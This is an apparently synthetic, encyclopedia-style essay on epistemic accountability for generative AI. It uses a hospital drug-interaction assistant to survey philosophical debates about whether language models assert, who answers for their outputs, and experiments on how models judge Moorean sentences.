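# Epistemic accountability for generative AI: who answers for what a system says, and how evaluation can help

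## What it means to answer for a claim

Epistemic accountability means that someone properly answers for the grounds of a claim, for how strongly they state it, and for correcting it if it turns out to be wrong. People have long held one another to account in this way in conversation, in print and in public office. Generative AI systems, which produce text, images or other content on request, complicate this practice because people believe and act on the statements they output, although it may be unclear whether anyone made those statements in the ordinary sense. The subject draws on epistemology (the philosophy of knowledge), the philosophy of language and the study of public administration. It differs from the study of accuracy because whether a statement is true does not determine whether anyone answers for it, or how well.

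Suppose a hospital gives its doctors an assistant, a chat program that runs on a large language model. A doctor wants to prescribe an antibiotic to a patient who already takes a blood thinner, and asks the assistant whether the patient can take both. The assistant answers, "Yes, the patient can take these two drugs together", and the doctor writes the prescription. One company trained the model, another built and sold the assistant, the hospital bought it, the hospital's pharmacists wrote the guidelines it searches, and the doctor acted on its answer. If the patient asks why anyone should believe that answer, it is far from obvious which of these parties has to reply.

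A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is, given the text so far. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. Developers set the network's internal numbers by training it on very large amounts of text, then adjust them so that the answers follow instructions and score well with human raters or automatic checks. This procedure does not look up facts about the two drugs. Retrieval adds a lookup step. Before the model starts, a search program finds passages in a chosen collection, here the hospital's drug guidelines, and places them in the model's input. The answer then tends to draw on these passages, but it may still misread them or go beyond them. Jing (2026) observes in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* that a cited page can be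 real and still not support the judgement that cites it.

### Challenging a speaker and passing the challenge on

A person who asserts something, or presents it as true, takes on a commitment. In *The definition of assertion*, Marsili (2024) follows a tradition from Charles Sanders Peirce to Robert Brandom and divides this commitment into two parts. The speaker is open to criticism if the statement is false, and must respond to legitimate challenges by giving reasons, pointing to the source they relied on, or retracting the statement. How much the speaker has to answer for depends on how strongly they spoke. If a colleague tells the doctor, "I guess the two drugs are compatible," the doctor can ask why the colleague thinks so, but "Do you really know that?" would be an odd reply to a guess. If the colleague had stated flatly that the drugs are compatible, they would have to answer that question.

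Someone challenged on a claim they learned from another person can refer the challenger to that person. Philosophers of testimony (telling someone something so that they may believe it on the teller's word) call this "passing the epistemic buck". Boyd (2022), in *Testimonial Epistemic Rights in Online Spaces*, illustrates it with a baseball score. A fan asks Ken who won last night, believes his answer and repeats it to a third person, who has grounds for doubt. The fan may reply that Ken said so, and may also complain to Ken if he was wrong. People have neither right when they form a belief by looking, remembering or working things out, because nobody else did the work for them.

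Philosophers disagree about where these rights come from, and the disagreement affects who holds them. Boyd describes two answers from Sanford Goldberg. In 2006 Goldberg traced the right to pass the buck to reliance on a rational being, which a hearer may expect to have met its epistemic responsibilities. An instrument, however informative, has no such responsibilities. In 2015 he based the right on the act of asserting. Assertion has a norm (on one much-discussed view, assert only what you know), so anyone who receives an assertion may hold the speaker to that norm. McMyler (2013), in *The epistemic significance of address*, argues that only the people a speaker addresses may hand back the burden of justification, not those who overhear. If a pharmacist on a ward tells the doctor that the drugs are compatible and the patient overhears, the patient has a claim on the pharmacist under Goldberg's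 later view, but only the doctor has one under McMyler's.

McMyler also holds that a speaker who takes responsibility for a claim thereby helps give the hearer a reason to believe it. Hinchman, reviewing McMyler's 2011 book *Testimony, Trust, and Authority*, objects that a speaker can take full responsibility for defending a claim and still be unreliable on the subject, and that readiness to answer does not make the claim more likely to be true. A few pages from the end of the book, McMyler has to add that the speaker must be competent and reliable, and this condition then supplies all the evidence for the claim. Hinchman also objects to McMyler's view that a hearer cannot pass a challenge back to an insincere speaker, who only pretends to take responsibility. Hinchman replies that a liar who cannot or will not answer still owes an answer. Both objections seem right. A speaker owes a reply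 because they told someone something, whatever their motives, and owing that reply is no evidence that what they said is true.

When a patient questions a claim and the doctor points to the assistant, the challenge either reaches some other person or organisation or stops there. Schlangen (2025), in the lecture *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, argues that it stops, because chatbots produce something that looks like assertion but has no speaker behind it who could suffer for breaking the commitment. This leaves people "holding the buck when they don't expect it". His premises about machines are open to dispute, but his description of the doctor's position is accurate unless somebody has agreed to answer the challenge.

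### Losing trust without incurring blame

A speaker who fails to meet a challenge usually loses credibility, and Kauppinen (2018), in *Epistemic Norms and Epistemic Accountability*, uses that loss to define epistemic norms. A norm, unlike a mere standard, is a rule that someone is accountable for following. An apple may fall short of the standard for apples, for example, but it isn't accountable for its colour. Kauppinen sorts norms by the response that a breach makes fitting, since different kinds of norm can regulate the same act, as when law and morality both forbid theft. Breaking a legal norm calls for a fine or another regulated punishment, breaking a social norm for ridicule or shunning, and breaking a moral norm for blame. A norm is epistemic if breaking it makes it fitting, other things being equal, to reduce epistemic trust in the person, provided that they have no excuse or exemption.

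Epistemic trust, as Kauppinen uses the term, includes a disposition to believe something just because a certain person believes it or sincerely asserts it, and a willingness to inquire into things together with that person. It also involves feeling confident in that person and feeling let down when they get something wrong. It does not depend on honesty, since one can regard a liar as extremely well informed. In Kauppinen's scheme, lying therefore breaks a moral norm but leaves the liar's epistemic credit intact.

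Most real failings mix the epistemic with the moral, because other people get hurt. To isolate a purely epistemic one, Kauppinen invents Speculative Sam, who announces in a pub that Putin is going to attack Ukraine with full force before the winter is over. Sam believes what he says. Asked for evidence, he offers only what everyone at the table already knows, plus a claim to understand the Russian soul. Nothing hangs on the remark, so resentment would be out of place. His friends will all the same take his word on world politics less readily from then on. (Russia's full-scale invasion came in 2022, years after Kauppinen wrote. It does nothing for Sam's grounds.)

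Kauppinen gives two replies to the objection that Sam's friends are only protecting themselves from bad information, not holding him to account. The first is that losing credibility is bad for a person, so it can change behaviour much as a punishment does. He draws on Miranda Fricker's work on epistemic injustice, the wrongs that people suffer as knowers, to note that someone whose word counts for nothing is in effect in the position of a child. The second is that people sometimes show distrust even when it is against their interests, for instance towards an influential figure in their own profession, which self-protection would not explain.

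The account also changes what counts as an excuse. Someone misled into a faulty inference by a famous logic professor keeps their credit, because the slip is not evidence of how they normally reason. Someone who acquired terrible habits of belief by growing up in a bizarre, isolated community loses credit, even though they could not help it and nobody should blame them. Kauppinen suggests that the fitting attitude toward people who lack the relevant capacities is neither trust nor distrust.

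Many epistemologists think such responses involve more than a loss of trust, and speak of epistemic blame. Boult's survey *Epistemic Blame* sorts their accounts into four groups. The emotion-based view identifies epistemic blame with resentment or indignation at someone who has broken an epistemic norm. On Jessica Brown's desire-based view, a blamer believes that someone has culpably "believed badly", wishes they had not, and so is ready to reproach them or ask for reasons. On Boult's own view, blame consists in a change to people's relationship as informants and fellow inquirers. The fourth view, Adam Piovarchy's, ties blame to cultivating agency. The emotion-based view was long the default, but it looks the least plausible for everyday lapses. In one of the survey's examples, Max reads unreliable tabloids to find out about Prince Harry's love life, and it is hard to imagine a colleague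 feeling indignant about that.

Boult's view is closest to Kauppinen's, since both centre on withdrawing trust, but they differ over fault. For Boult, blaming someone involves judging them to have been irresponsible, reckless or plain stupid, while Kauppinen reserves blame for moral matters and allows trust to fall even when nobody is culpable. Kauppinen's version is better suited to claims from organisations and machines, because we can apply it without first finding a culprit.

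### An actor and a forum

Informal disapproval has little effect on a hospital or a software company, so scholars of public administration have developed a more demanding notion of accountability for organisations. The word comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required England's property holders to render a count of what they possessed, which royal agents recorded in the Domesday Books. By the time Bovens wrote *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the word had come to stand for almost any virtue of government, which made it hard to establish whether a body such as the European Commission was accountable. Bovens therefore defines it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

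Account-giving of this kind usually has three stages. The actor tells the forum what they did and, especially after a failure, justifies it. The forum then questions whether the information is adequate or the conduct legitimate, and finally it passes judgment. A forum may be a superior, a journalist, a court, a parliament or an audit office, and it need not be the body that appointed the actor. The consequences may be fines, a forced resignation or just bad publicity, and someone other than the forum may impose them. Audit offices, for example, expose waste but usually leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

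Bovens insists that consequences must at least be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. For a similar reason, he says transparency is not the same as accountability. If the hospital puts a log of every answer from its assistant on the staff intranet, it becomes more transparent, but it is not accountable until a particular body, such as the committee that oversees medicines, can go through the log, demand an explanation from whoever runs the assistant, and act if the explanation is bad.

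Bovens's definition covers all conduct, from budgets to the private lives of politicians, so it doesn't specify what a good answer about a *claim* would contain. Kauppinen's account does, because epistemic trust depends on how people handle evidence. Bovens specifies who may ask and what happens next, which Kauppinen leaves vague.

### Cause, blame and liability

Writers use "answerability" for slightly different parts of this process. Bovens links it to the forum's questions, while *An Interactionist View of Accountability* uses it for the actor's initial duty to give reasons. In Jing's usage, which suits claims best, being answerable means owing reasons for a judgement and a response to counterexamples. Accountability exists when a workable institutional arrangement also secures correction, withdrawal and consequences. Answerability in this sense is easy to confuse with causing a false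 belief, deserving blame for it, or having to pay compensation for it.

Boyd uses an example to separate answering for a claim from causal responsibility. An artist fills a park with convincing holograms of cherry trees in bloom, and a visitor concludes that the cherry trees are in blossom. The artist caused the false belief and may have wronged the visitor, but has no claim to defend, having told the visitor nothing and done no shoddy epistemic work on the visitor's behalf. The counterpart in the hospital would be a technician whose server update left the assistant searching last year's guidelines. The technician has to explain the update but shouldn't be asked to defend the pharmacology.

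*On the Relevance of Self-Disclosure for Epistemic Responsibility* (Buckley, 2025) describes a case in which someone is answerable for a belief but not to blame for it. Diligent Doug lives in a community whose rulers have shut out all evidence of human-caused climate change. He often researches the subject at the library, reasons impeccably from what he finds and concludes that human-caused climate change is not real. Nobody should blame him, but Buckley argues that outsiders may still hold him accountable, by declining to take his word on the climate or by pointing him to evidence he has not seen. This differs from relying less on a broken thermometer, or on a man who talks in his sleep, because Doug's ability to reason is intact. It is debatable whether the loss of trust alone amounts to accountability, since people also discount a careful witness who had a poor view, without holding anything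 against the witness. But the case does establish that a blameless person can owe others reasons for a claim and a hearing for their objections. The same applies to a pharmacist who wrote a guideline on the best evidence of the day that turned out to be wrong.

Kauppinen's example of a driver illustrates liability. A reliable friend has assured the driver that the drinks contained very little alcohol. The driver feels sober, heads home, drives erratically and turns out to be over the limit. Resentment would be unfair, but the driver should still pay the fine. The driver owes it however good the explanation, and paying it doesn't explain what happened. Liability for a statement, the legal duty to bear the cost of a false or harmful one, can work in the same way. An insurer could compensate the hospital's patient in full without anybody finding out why the assistant returned that sentence.

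### Five working demands

Taken together, these accounts yield five demands that one can make of any claim on which people rely.

1. There is an identifiable bearer. A challenge that a hearer passes back has to reach some person or organisation, and a forum needs an actor to question.
2. The bearer can state reasons. Marsili's speaker owes them to a challenger, and Bovens's actor owes them to a forum.
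3. Objections can change the claim. A forum that asks questions without any prospect of altering the outcome has an audience's role.
4. There is a way to withdraw the claim. In conversation a speaker simply takes it back. Once hearers have repeated it or acted on it, the withdrawal has to reach them too.
5. Someone bears the consequences, whether these are lost trust, the work of putting things right or a formal sanction.

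Jing, of Fudan University, reaches nearly the same five conditions by asking when a humanistic interpretation, such as a historian's account of why something happened, counts as established. Jing argues that success on limited tests is not enough. Three conditions form the core of what Jing calls responsibility for judgement: readers can attribute the judgement to someone, that bearer can state the reasons for it, and counterexamples can change it. Two "executive" conditions give this core institutional effect: the bearer can downgrade or withdraw the conclusion, and a person or an explicit structure bears the consequences.

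Jing adds several details that also apply to the hospital. A signature or a model's name is not enough for attribution, because readers need to know who put forward the key judgements and who maintains them now. The reasons should cover the materials and their versions, the role of each piece of evidence and the main alternatives the bearer rejected, but private notes may stay private. There can be several bearers if the division of labour is visible. A channel that collects feedback but cannot affect the conclusion, as is the case with many thumbs-down buttons, is responsive only in form.

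Jing's interpretations have already won recognition, and scholars may revise them over years, but the doctor needs an answer in minutes. A correction that arrives after the patient has swallowed the tablets has largely failed, so withdrawal on a ward must be fast and must reach particular people. Jing also warns against using the conditions to score a text once, before publication. This warning applies more strongly to the assistant, because nobody can tell whether objections change its answers until somebody objects.

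Rowe's note *Epistemic accountability* (2026) has a shorter list, drawn up with the education of health professionals in mind: interrogability, traceability and reputational cost. A student can make a teacher defend a claim or retract it, a reader can follow a textbook's claims to their evidence, and teachers and authors suffer professionally for persistent errors. Interrogability covers giving reasons, answering objections and, within a single conversation, withdrawing a claim. Traceability covers less than the demand for reasons, since a link to a guideline shows where a claim came from but not why the guideline settles the case of a patient with failing kidneys. Rowe doesn't list an identifiable bearer, perhaps because a student usually knows who the teacher is, but identifying the bearer is the main difficulty with the hospital assistant.

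Suppose the assistant's sentence is true. The two drugs do not interact, and the patient recovers. A ward pharmacist who remembers a warning about a related antibiotic asks what the answer was based on. The doctor relied on the assistant alone. The seller replies that the hospital chose the documents, the hospital replies that its doctors must check everything themselves, and no record survives of which passages the search supplied. The claim has no bearer, and it fails the other demands as a result: nobody can give reasons for it, take up the pharmacist's objection or withdraw the claim, and nobody's standing depends on it. No one came to harm, but the pharmacist cannot find out whether the answer followed from the right guideline or was right by luck. If the manufacturer changes its advice next month, the same sentence may keep appearing on the ward's screens. Jing describes a similar situation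 in old software that still runs although no one can explain or safely modify it.

Suppose instead that the sentence is false, and that the hospital's chief pharmacist has agreed to answer for whatever the assistant outputs about drug interactions. The answer came from a guideline she signed, which lists its supporting studies. The patient starts to bleed, and the doctor objects. The pharmacist sets out her grounds, compares them with newer case reports and concludes that the guideline was wrong. She withdraws it that afternoon, removes it from the collection the assistant searches and calls every doctor who received the same answer. The medicines committee questions her and now requires a second reader for each guideline. The claim meets all five demands. On Kauppinen's account, her colleagues may not even have reason to trust her less. If the norm is to assert only what one knows, she broke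 it, but she has an excuse, because she followed the evidence available at the time.

None of this undid the patient's bleeding, and a correct answer that nobody stood behind would have been better for this patient. The pharmacist's telephone calls are meant to protect others who were about to take the same two drugs. Jing similarly concedes that, in scholarship, public arrangements of this kind make people more likely to discover and correct errors but do not guarantee that an interpretation is true.

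## Can a language model answer for what it says?

No one in either version of the hospital story asked the assistant to answer for its sentence about the two drugs. If a doctor had typed "Are you sure?", the assistant would have output grounds for the claim. If the doctor had reported that the patient was bleeding, it would probably have output an apology and a different answer. These replies look much like the reasons and retractions that a human speaker owes a challenger. If they are equivalent, the assistant could be the bearer of its own claims, and the hospital would not need a pharmacist in that role. Philosophers disagree about whether they are equivalent, and those who deny it disagree about what is missing.

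### The testimony gap

Writers on the ethics of machines have long worried about a "responsibility gap". If a machine that learns from data does harm, the machine cannot be responsible, and the people around it may have had too little control to be blamed fairly. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) argues that the same considerations create a second gap, in what people have reason to believe. The argument has four steps.

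1. Asserting something is an act, and anyone who asserts is responsible for that act and for defending the claim.
2. Machines cannot be morally responsible for what they do.
3. So machines do not assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.
4. A machine's output therefore gives nobody a reason for belief or action unless one or more people accept responsibility for it.

Sparrow and Flenady consider the second step nearly uncontroversial, and they add their own reason for it. Responsibility involves remorse and punishment, and people tell remorse from irritation by someone's face and tone of voice. Nobody would know how to recognize remorse in something shaped like a filing cabinet. Many philosophers would deny that moral agency depends on having a certain kind of body, but the argument works equally well with any other reason for denying that machines are moral agents.

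Robert Brandom explains meaning through inference. On his account, understanding the word "copper" means knowing what follows from calling something copper and what that rules out. Someone who says that a wire is pure copper ought to accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is aluminium. An assertion is therefore a *commitment* to the claim, to its consequences and to defending it with reasons. An *entitlement* is the authority to make the claim. People in conversation keep score by tracking what the others have committed themselves to and whether they are entitled to it. Speakers cannot decide their own score. To use Brandom's example, I may think I am a good chess player, but whether I have that status depends on the players whose judgement I respect.

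Actions affect the score too. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who walks into a room, announces that the house is on fire and does not try to leave. The child cannot really mean the words, because the child has no idea what they commit a person to doing. Similarly, a pharmacist who says that two drugs are compatible but refuses to dispense them together gives the doctor reason to doubt that she meant it.

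Brandom contrasts such speakers with a parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red" reliably when it sees something red. A listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, just as they could from a photocell that responds to certain wavelengths. But the parrot has not committed itself to the claim that the object has a colour, or that it isn't green. In Brandom's words, it is "functioning at most as a measuring instrument". When a person says "That is red", the listener can use *what they said* as a premise and hold them to it. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like the squawks.

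A language model differs from the parrot in that it can also output that red things are coloured and are not green. Sparrow and Flenady reply that concepts are also connected to action, and that ChatGPT can neither stop when a light turns red nor be responsible if it fails to. The point about stopping is weak support, since driverless cars are already on the roads and developers have connected conversational systems to robots. The point about responsibility simply repeats the claim that machines cannot be responsible.

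Step 4 claims too much. If a reliable squawk is evidence that something red is nearby, a reliable output is evidence too, whether or not anybody has accepted responsibility for it. Sparrow and Flenady themselves allow that someone may watch a machine over time, find that its outputs track some phenomenon, and form beliefs on that basis, though the observer is then responsible for forming them. The argument supports only the narrower conclusion that nobody can take the output as someone's word, and so nobody can pass a challenge back to the machine.

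Another difficulty is that steps 1 and 2 may concern different kinds of responsibility. In Brandom's account, speakers are responsible for justifying their claims, whereas step 2 is about moral responsibility, which involves remorse and punishment. Kauppinen's Speculative Sam lost his friends' trust over a remark that gave nobody grounds for moral complaint. One can therefore agree that machines are not moral agents and still ask whether they could be accountable as Sam was, by losing others' trust. Sparrow and Flenady point out that people feel shame over missed details and that professions punish egregious errors. That is true of doctors, but it hardly settles whether casual talk in a pub carries moral responsibility.

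### What a system would have to lose

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set a less demanding standard than moral agency. They argue that to be capable of assertion, an entity must produce outputs with a descriptive function, and the agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it. The second requirement follows from their view that assertion is a social practice governed by norms.

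An output has a descriptive function if it is supposed to be true or informative. A language model's initial training only teaches it to predict the next token, so its outputs don't yet have this function. Given the opening of a leaflet on miracle cures, the model will tend to continue the leaflet. Developers can then fine-tune the model (train it further) to give correct answers or to stay within the sources supplied to it. Butlin and Viebahn think a model fine-tuned in this way may meet the first requirement. The hospital's assistant would probably meet it if its seller fine-tuned it to keep to the drug guidelines.

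Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, set out Butlin and Viebahn's three conditions for sanction. Those who deal with the speaker must track its credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this tracking, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Users can track how often a chatbot is right. Some chatbots may also be sensitive to this, since developers often train them on human ratings, and low ratings of past answers change later ones. But chatbots fail the third condition, because losing credibility is not bad for them.

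A hypothetical thermometer shows why the third condition is needed. It has a button that people press when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses it cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its accuracy and it responds, but it would be odd to say they are sanctioning it, because nothing bad has happened to it. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about some properties of itself or its surroundings, for a loss of credibility to be bad for it. They see little reason to think current chatbots fit either description.

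When engineers speak of penalties and rewards in retraining, they mean numbers that an algorithm uses to adjust the model's weights. A penalty changes what the model will output next time, as the button changes the thermometer, but the name doesn't mean that it punishes anyone. The seller is sanctionable, because losing users does harm it. If the hospital's doctors stop consulting the assistant, the seller may lose the contract, and fear of that may well lead it to improve the product.

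Persistent memory is a harder case. Suppose the assistant keeps notes between conversations and records that one doctor caught it in an error about antibiotics. It could then send her a correction when the guideline changes, or answer her more cautiously next time. Unlike retraining, this links one person's challenge to what the system later tells that person, so she is keeping score of the same thing over time. But a thermometer that logs its button presses also has a memory. The record would have to matter to the system, and storing it does not show that it does. However, Butlin and Viebahn offer no full theory of what interests are, which leaves their verdict open to challenge. A system that protected its reputation for accuracy in many different settings, even when doing so hindered its other goals, would arguably care about a property of itself, whether or not it was conscious.

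### Half a speaker, or a character in a game

Williams and Bayne accept that current chatbots meet some conditions for assertion and miss others, but they resist the conclusion that chatbots do not assert at all. They point out that chatbots switch between reporting, joking, warning and telling stories, and that people complain about false statements in a report but not in a story. Chatbots also defend and retract their outputs, imperfectly but far better than an instrument such as a thermometer does. The objections to their view are that chatbots do not understand their words, have no beliefs or intentions, cannot reason well about other minds and are not subject to norms.

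Williams and Bayne reply that all these capacities come in degrees. A toddler who is asked "What did you do today?" and says "zoo!" is doing something close to asserting. The child may have a muddled idea of what a zoo is and little sense of what the listener knows. Losing credibility isn't bad for toddlers in any robust sense either, although they do learn when a carer says "that's not a dinosaur, that's a rhinoceros". Williams and Bayne call such speakers *proto-asserters* and include chatbots among them, with a different mixture of strengths. Their evidence includes a 2024 experiment in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found directions in the internal activity of two LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along these directions made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. States that work like this are at least somewhat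 like beliefs.

The self-cleaning thermometer might also count as a proto-asserter, since it meets two of the three conditions on sanction. Williams and Bayne reply that it lacks nearly everything else, since it cannot explain its readings, switch between kinds of speech or represent anything abstractly. This seems a fair reply, and proto-assertion is probably the best short description of how chatbots use language. The description is less useful to the patient on the ward, because a speaker that only partly asserts still leaves no one to answer the patient's challenge. When a toddler says that the stove is off, a sensible adult checks, and if the claim turns out to matter, the parents have to explain.

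Another way to accommodate machines is to change the theory of assertion. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) predicted that philosophers would find existing theories too centred on human beings and would develop a more abstract notion that fits machines. They did not develop one themselves, partly because one of them doubts that assertion is a useful category. Their running example is a neural network that gives Lucie, a mortgage applicant, a credit score of 550. On John MacFarlane's theory, which they list, a person who asserts something is committed to withdrawing it if it proves untrue. If the revised notion dropped that commitment, the network could count as asserting that Lucie is a high risk, but she would still have nobody to challenge if the claim were wrong.

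Most accounts of meaning imply that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless, since the program has no intention to communicate and follows no conventions. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, keeps these accounts but argues that the output is *fictionally* meaningful, because users engage in make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who speaks. He takes the idea from Kendall Walton, who observed that make-believe can teach people about real things. Someone who says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites others to imagine Italy as a boot, and they learn where the town is. A user who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets "Ouagadougou" learns something in a similar way.

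On this fictionalist view, users need not be confused. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, was alarmed when his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone, and he spoke of delusional thinking. Mallory thinks she may just have been imagining, as a theatre audience does. Williams and Bayne object that, on Mallory's account, chatbots differ from pocket calculators only in being more effective props. The objection has force as a claim about what the systems can do, but fictionalism still describes the doctor's predicament well. Within the make-believe, a knowledgeable colleague has told the doctor that the drugs are compatible, but the prescription is real and nobody has actually told the doctor that.

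### Respect and the airport loudspeaker

Almotahari (2025) argues in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* that language models lack an attitude towards the listener called discursive respect. This is a disposition to give proper weight to a conversational partner's goal when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. When assertion works as it should, speakers pass on knowledge by cooperating with their listeners, and cooperation requires this respect. An entity incapable of discursive respect therefore cannot assert, in the sense of passing on knowledge through such cooperation.

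Almotahari argues indirectly that language models lack discursive respect. In a joint enterprise, respect calls for respect in return, because a person who benefits from a partner's cooperation without doing their own share is "mooching". If a model had discursive respect for its users, they would therefore owe it some consideration. Anyone who walks away while someone is mid-sentence owes an explanation or an apology, but a user who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is still answering owes it nothing. Almotahari concludes that the model had no such respect. Some users do feel that they ought to be polite to chatbots, but the paper compares them to video-game players who dislike hurting a virtual dog although they know it isn't a dog.

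It is questionable to infer that the model lacks the relevant disposition because users have no duty to it. Almotahari suggests that users owe the model nothing because disrespect cannot hurt it or make it "feel small". The same would be true of a system that gave great weight to its users' goals but had no welfare of its own. Almotahari can reply that a disposition without this vulnerability would not create obligations, as respect does between people. The remaining question is whether a speaker has to be capable of being harmed, which is very nearly Butlin and Viebahn's third condition.

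Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, who think that machines can assert, offer an example that tests all these views. When an airport employee announces over the loudspeaker that a flight has moved to another gate, the employee is making an assertion. Why isn't it an assertion when a computer produces the same announcement? It has the same function, it sounds the same, and passengers seem to learn from it in the same way. Almotahari denies the last point. If the computer runs a present-day language model, it isn't cooperating with the passengers, so they must learn from it in another way.

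Almotahari assumes that the employee isn't performing a mindless task robotically. But reading out gate changes comes close to that. An employee who just reads out whatever appears on her screen gives the passengers' travel plans no more weight than the computer does. If cooperation has to come from whoever or whatever makes the announcement, hers isn't cooperative either.

Freiman and Miller's computer seems to assert so easily because the airport already answers for the announcement. A passenger who goes to the wrong gate and misses the flight will complain to the airport or the airline, whether the voice on the loudspeaker was an employee's or a computer's. Somebody there decided what the message should be, and the employee or computer only passed it on. Williams and Bayne stress that chatbots are different because an algorithm generates their sentences with no direct human involvement.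 Suppose the airport installs a language model that answers individual questions, and it tells a passenger that forty minutes is long enough to change terminals. No employee chose or checked that sentence. The passenger may rely on it just as they would on the gate announcement, but unless the airport has agreed to answer for whatever the model outputs, perhaps nobody does.

### Learning from things that answer for nothing

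The core of the reliabilist objection is that people mainly need accurate information. Most passengers, for example, want to reach the right gate and do not care who asserted what. Reliabilists hold, roughly, that a true belief is knowledge if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. Clocks and thermometers give people knowledge in this way, although they cannot defend their readings. On this view, a sufficiently accurate language model could do the same, and its inability to answer for what it says would be no more of a drawback than a clock's.

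Philosophers who deny that machines assert can concede much of this. Almotahari borrows Edward Craig's distinction between an informant, who tells people things, and an indicator, from which people can learn things, and grants that models might be indicators, like reliable clocks, or might resemble animals that signal to one another. Mallory likewise compares chatbots to scientific instruments. The objection is therefore compatible with the claim that models do not assert, but it refutes the idea that an output with nobody behind it is worthless as evidence.

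Even so, a language model is hard to treat as an instrument. A thermometer measures one quantity over a stated range, and someone has checked it against a standard across that range. The hospital's assistant responds on any subject a doctor raises, and its accuracy on common pairs of drugs may be a poor guide to its accuracy on a rare one. Somebody also has to decide which comparisons are relevant and whether the results are good enough. When people rely on an instrument, they normally rely on the work of unnamed people who could explain and defend it.

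Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, raises a different difficulty for the reliabilist. He accepts that generative AI is generally reliable, meaning that its answers are very probably accurate, but argues that trusting it is still not a way to gain knowledge. On his view, knowledge requires *safety*, which means that the belief could not easily have been false. A parachute that opens 99 per cent of the time but, because of a design flaw, nearly fails on every jump is reliable, yet nobody should trust it. Similarly, someone who believes that their lottery ticket has lost, simply because the odds were so long, is almost certainly right but doesn't know it, since a few balls falling differently would have made the belief false. Someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper does know, because newspapers take great care to print the right numbers.

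Pritchard thinks that generative AI usually produces true answers because it has learned to imitate how experts respond, but that it also fabricates facts and even sources, often in surprising places. He attributes this to what Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference", a lack of concern for whether an answer is true. A person can still gain knowledge with the help of AI by checking its answers against something independent, but not by trusting it with no other basis for the belief.

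The distinction between reliable and safe is a good one, but Pritchard applies it too broadly. How easily a belief could have been false depends on how the person came to hold it. When the assistant repeats a clear sentence from the hospital's guideline on a common pair of drugs, it may be hard to find a slight change in circumstances that would have produced a wrong answer. Such a change may be easy to find when a doctor asks about a new drug that no guideline mentions. Fabricated answers prove only that some outputs are fragile. Pritchard also claims that generative AI merely mimics thought and understands nothing, which Williams and Bayne dispute, but his argument about safety does not depend on that claim.

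In practice, a doctor usually cannot tell whether an answer is fragile, because fragile answers read as fluently as the others. This is a reason to want both checks and people who know where the system tends to fail. But safety is not a form of accountability, since a good thermometer is safe without answering for its readings, and a colleague can answer very well for a diagnosis that was nearly wrong.

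### Moore's paradox and the limits of behaviour

Experiments might settle whether language models grasp what assertion requires of a speaker. The philosopher G. E. Moore supplied a suitable kind of example in 1942. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, since it often rains without the speaker knowing, but nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that a speaker who asserts the first half presents herself as believing it, and the second half denies that belief. The absurdity disappears if she is only reading the words aloud. A system that detects the absurdity when the sentence is asserted, but not when it is read aloud, is therefore responding to something about assertion and not just to the words.

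In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how twelve language models judge Moorean sentences, in which a speaker asserts something and then denies believing it. Eleven of the models had downloadable weights and came from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families; the other was Claude Haiku 5.5. The researchers picked 200 simple propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", from candidates generated by a language model. They gave each proposition three endings: a Moorean one ("but I don't believe that"), a coherent one ("but that's okay") and a contradictory one ("but it isn't"). The models judged whether a speaker called Robin made sense, both with and without a reasoning mode in which they write out intermediate steps first. Like people, the models judged that the Moorean sentences made less sense than the coherent ones but more than the contradictions, except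 for Haiku in reasoning mode.

Two further tests checked whether the models had just memorised a familiar string of words. In the first, the researchers paraphrased the Moorean sentences or inserted other material between their halves, and no model family accepted the altered versions more often than the originals. In the second, Robin was a pupil whose teacher had asked her to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment. Acceptance of the Moorean sentence rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without, compared with only 6 and 15 points for the coherent sentence. Acceptance of a Moorean sentence that was not on the worksheet ("It's my turn, but I don't believe that") fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without. Most models evidently distinguished reading a sentence from asserting it.

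Zheng and colleagues then asked how the models reached these judgements. They described twelve situations that differed in the facts, in Robin's evidence and beliefs, and in whether she was asserting, reading, teasing or misspeaking. Each model rated from 0 to 10 how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in each situation, which showed how it modelled a speaker. In a separate task, it rated how likely each situation was given what Robin had said, which showed how it modelled a listener. If a model interprets sentences by reasoning about speakers, the two sets of ratings should match. Given the Moorean sentence, it should rate a situation as likely only if it also rates Robin as likely to say that sentence there.

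The models' judgments as speakers and as listeners mostly did not match. Suppose Robin has seen engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but cannot believe it. Most of the models predicted that she would say the skywalk is *not* safe, which follows the rule "assert only what you believe", and ruled out "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe that". Yet when given the sentence they had ruled out, they accepted Robin's situation as one in which someone could have said it. Without reasoning, the listeners in each model family accepted between 2 and 34 per cent of the situations that their own speakers had ruled out. With reasoning, they accepted between 27 and 58 per cent.

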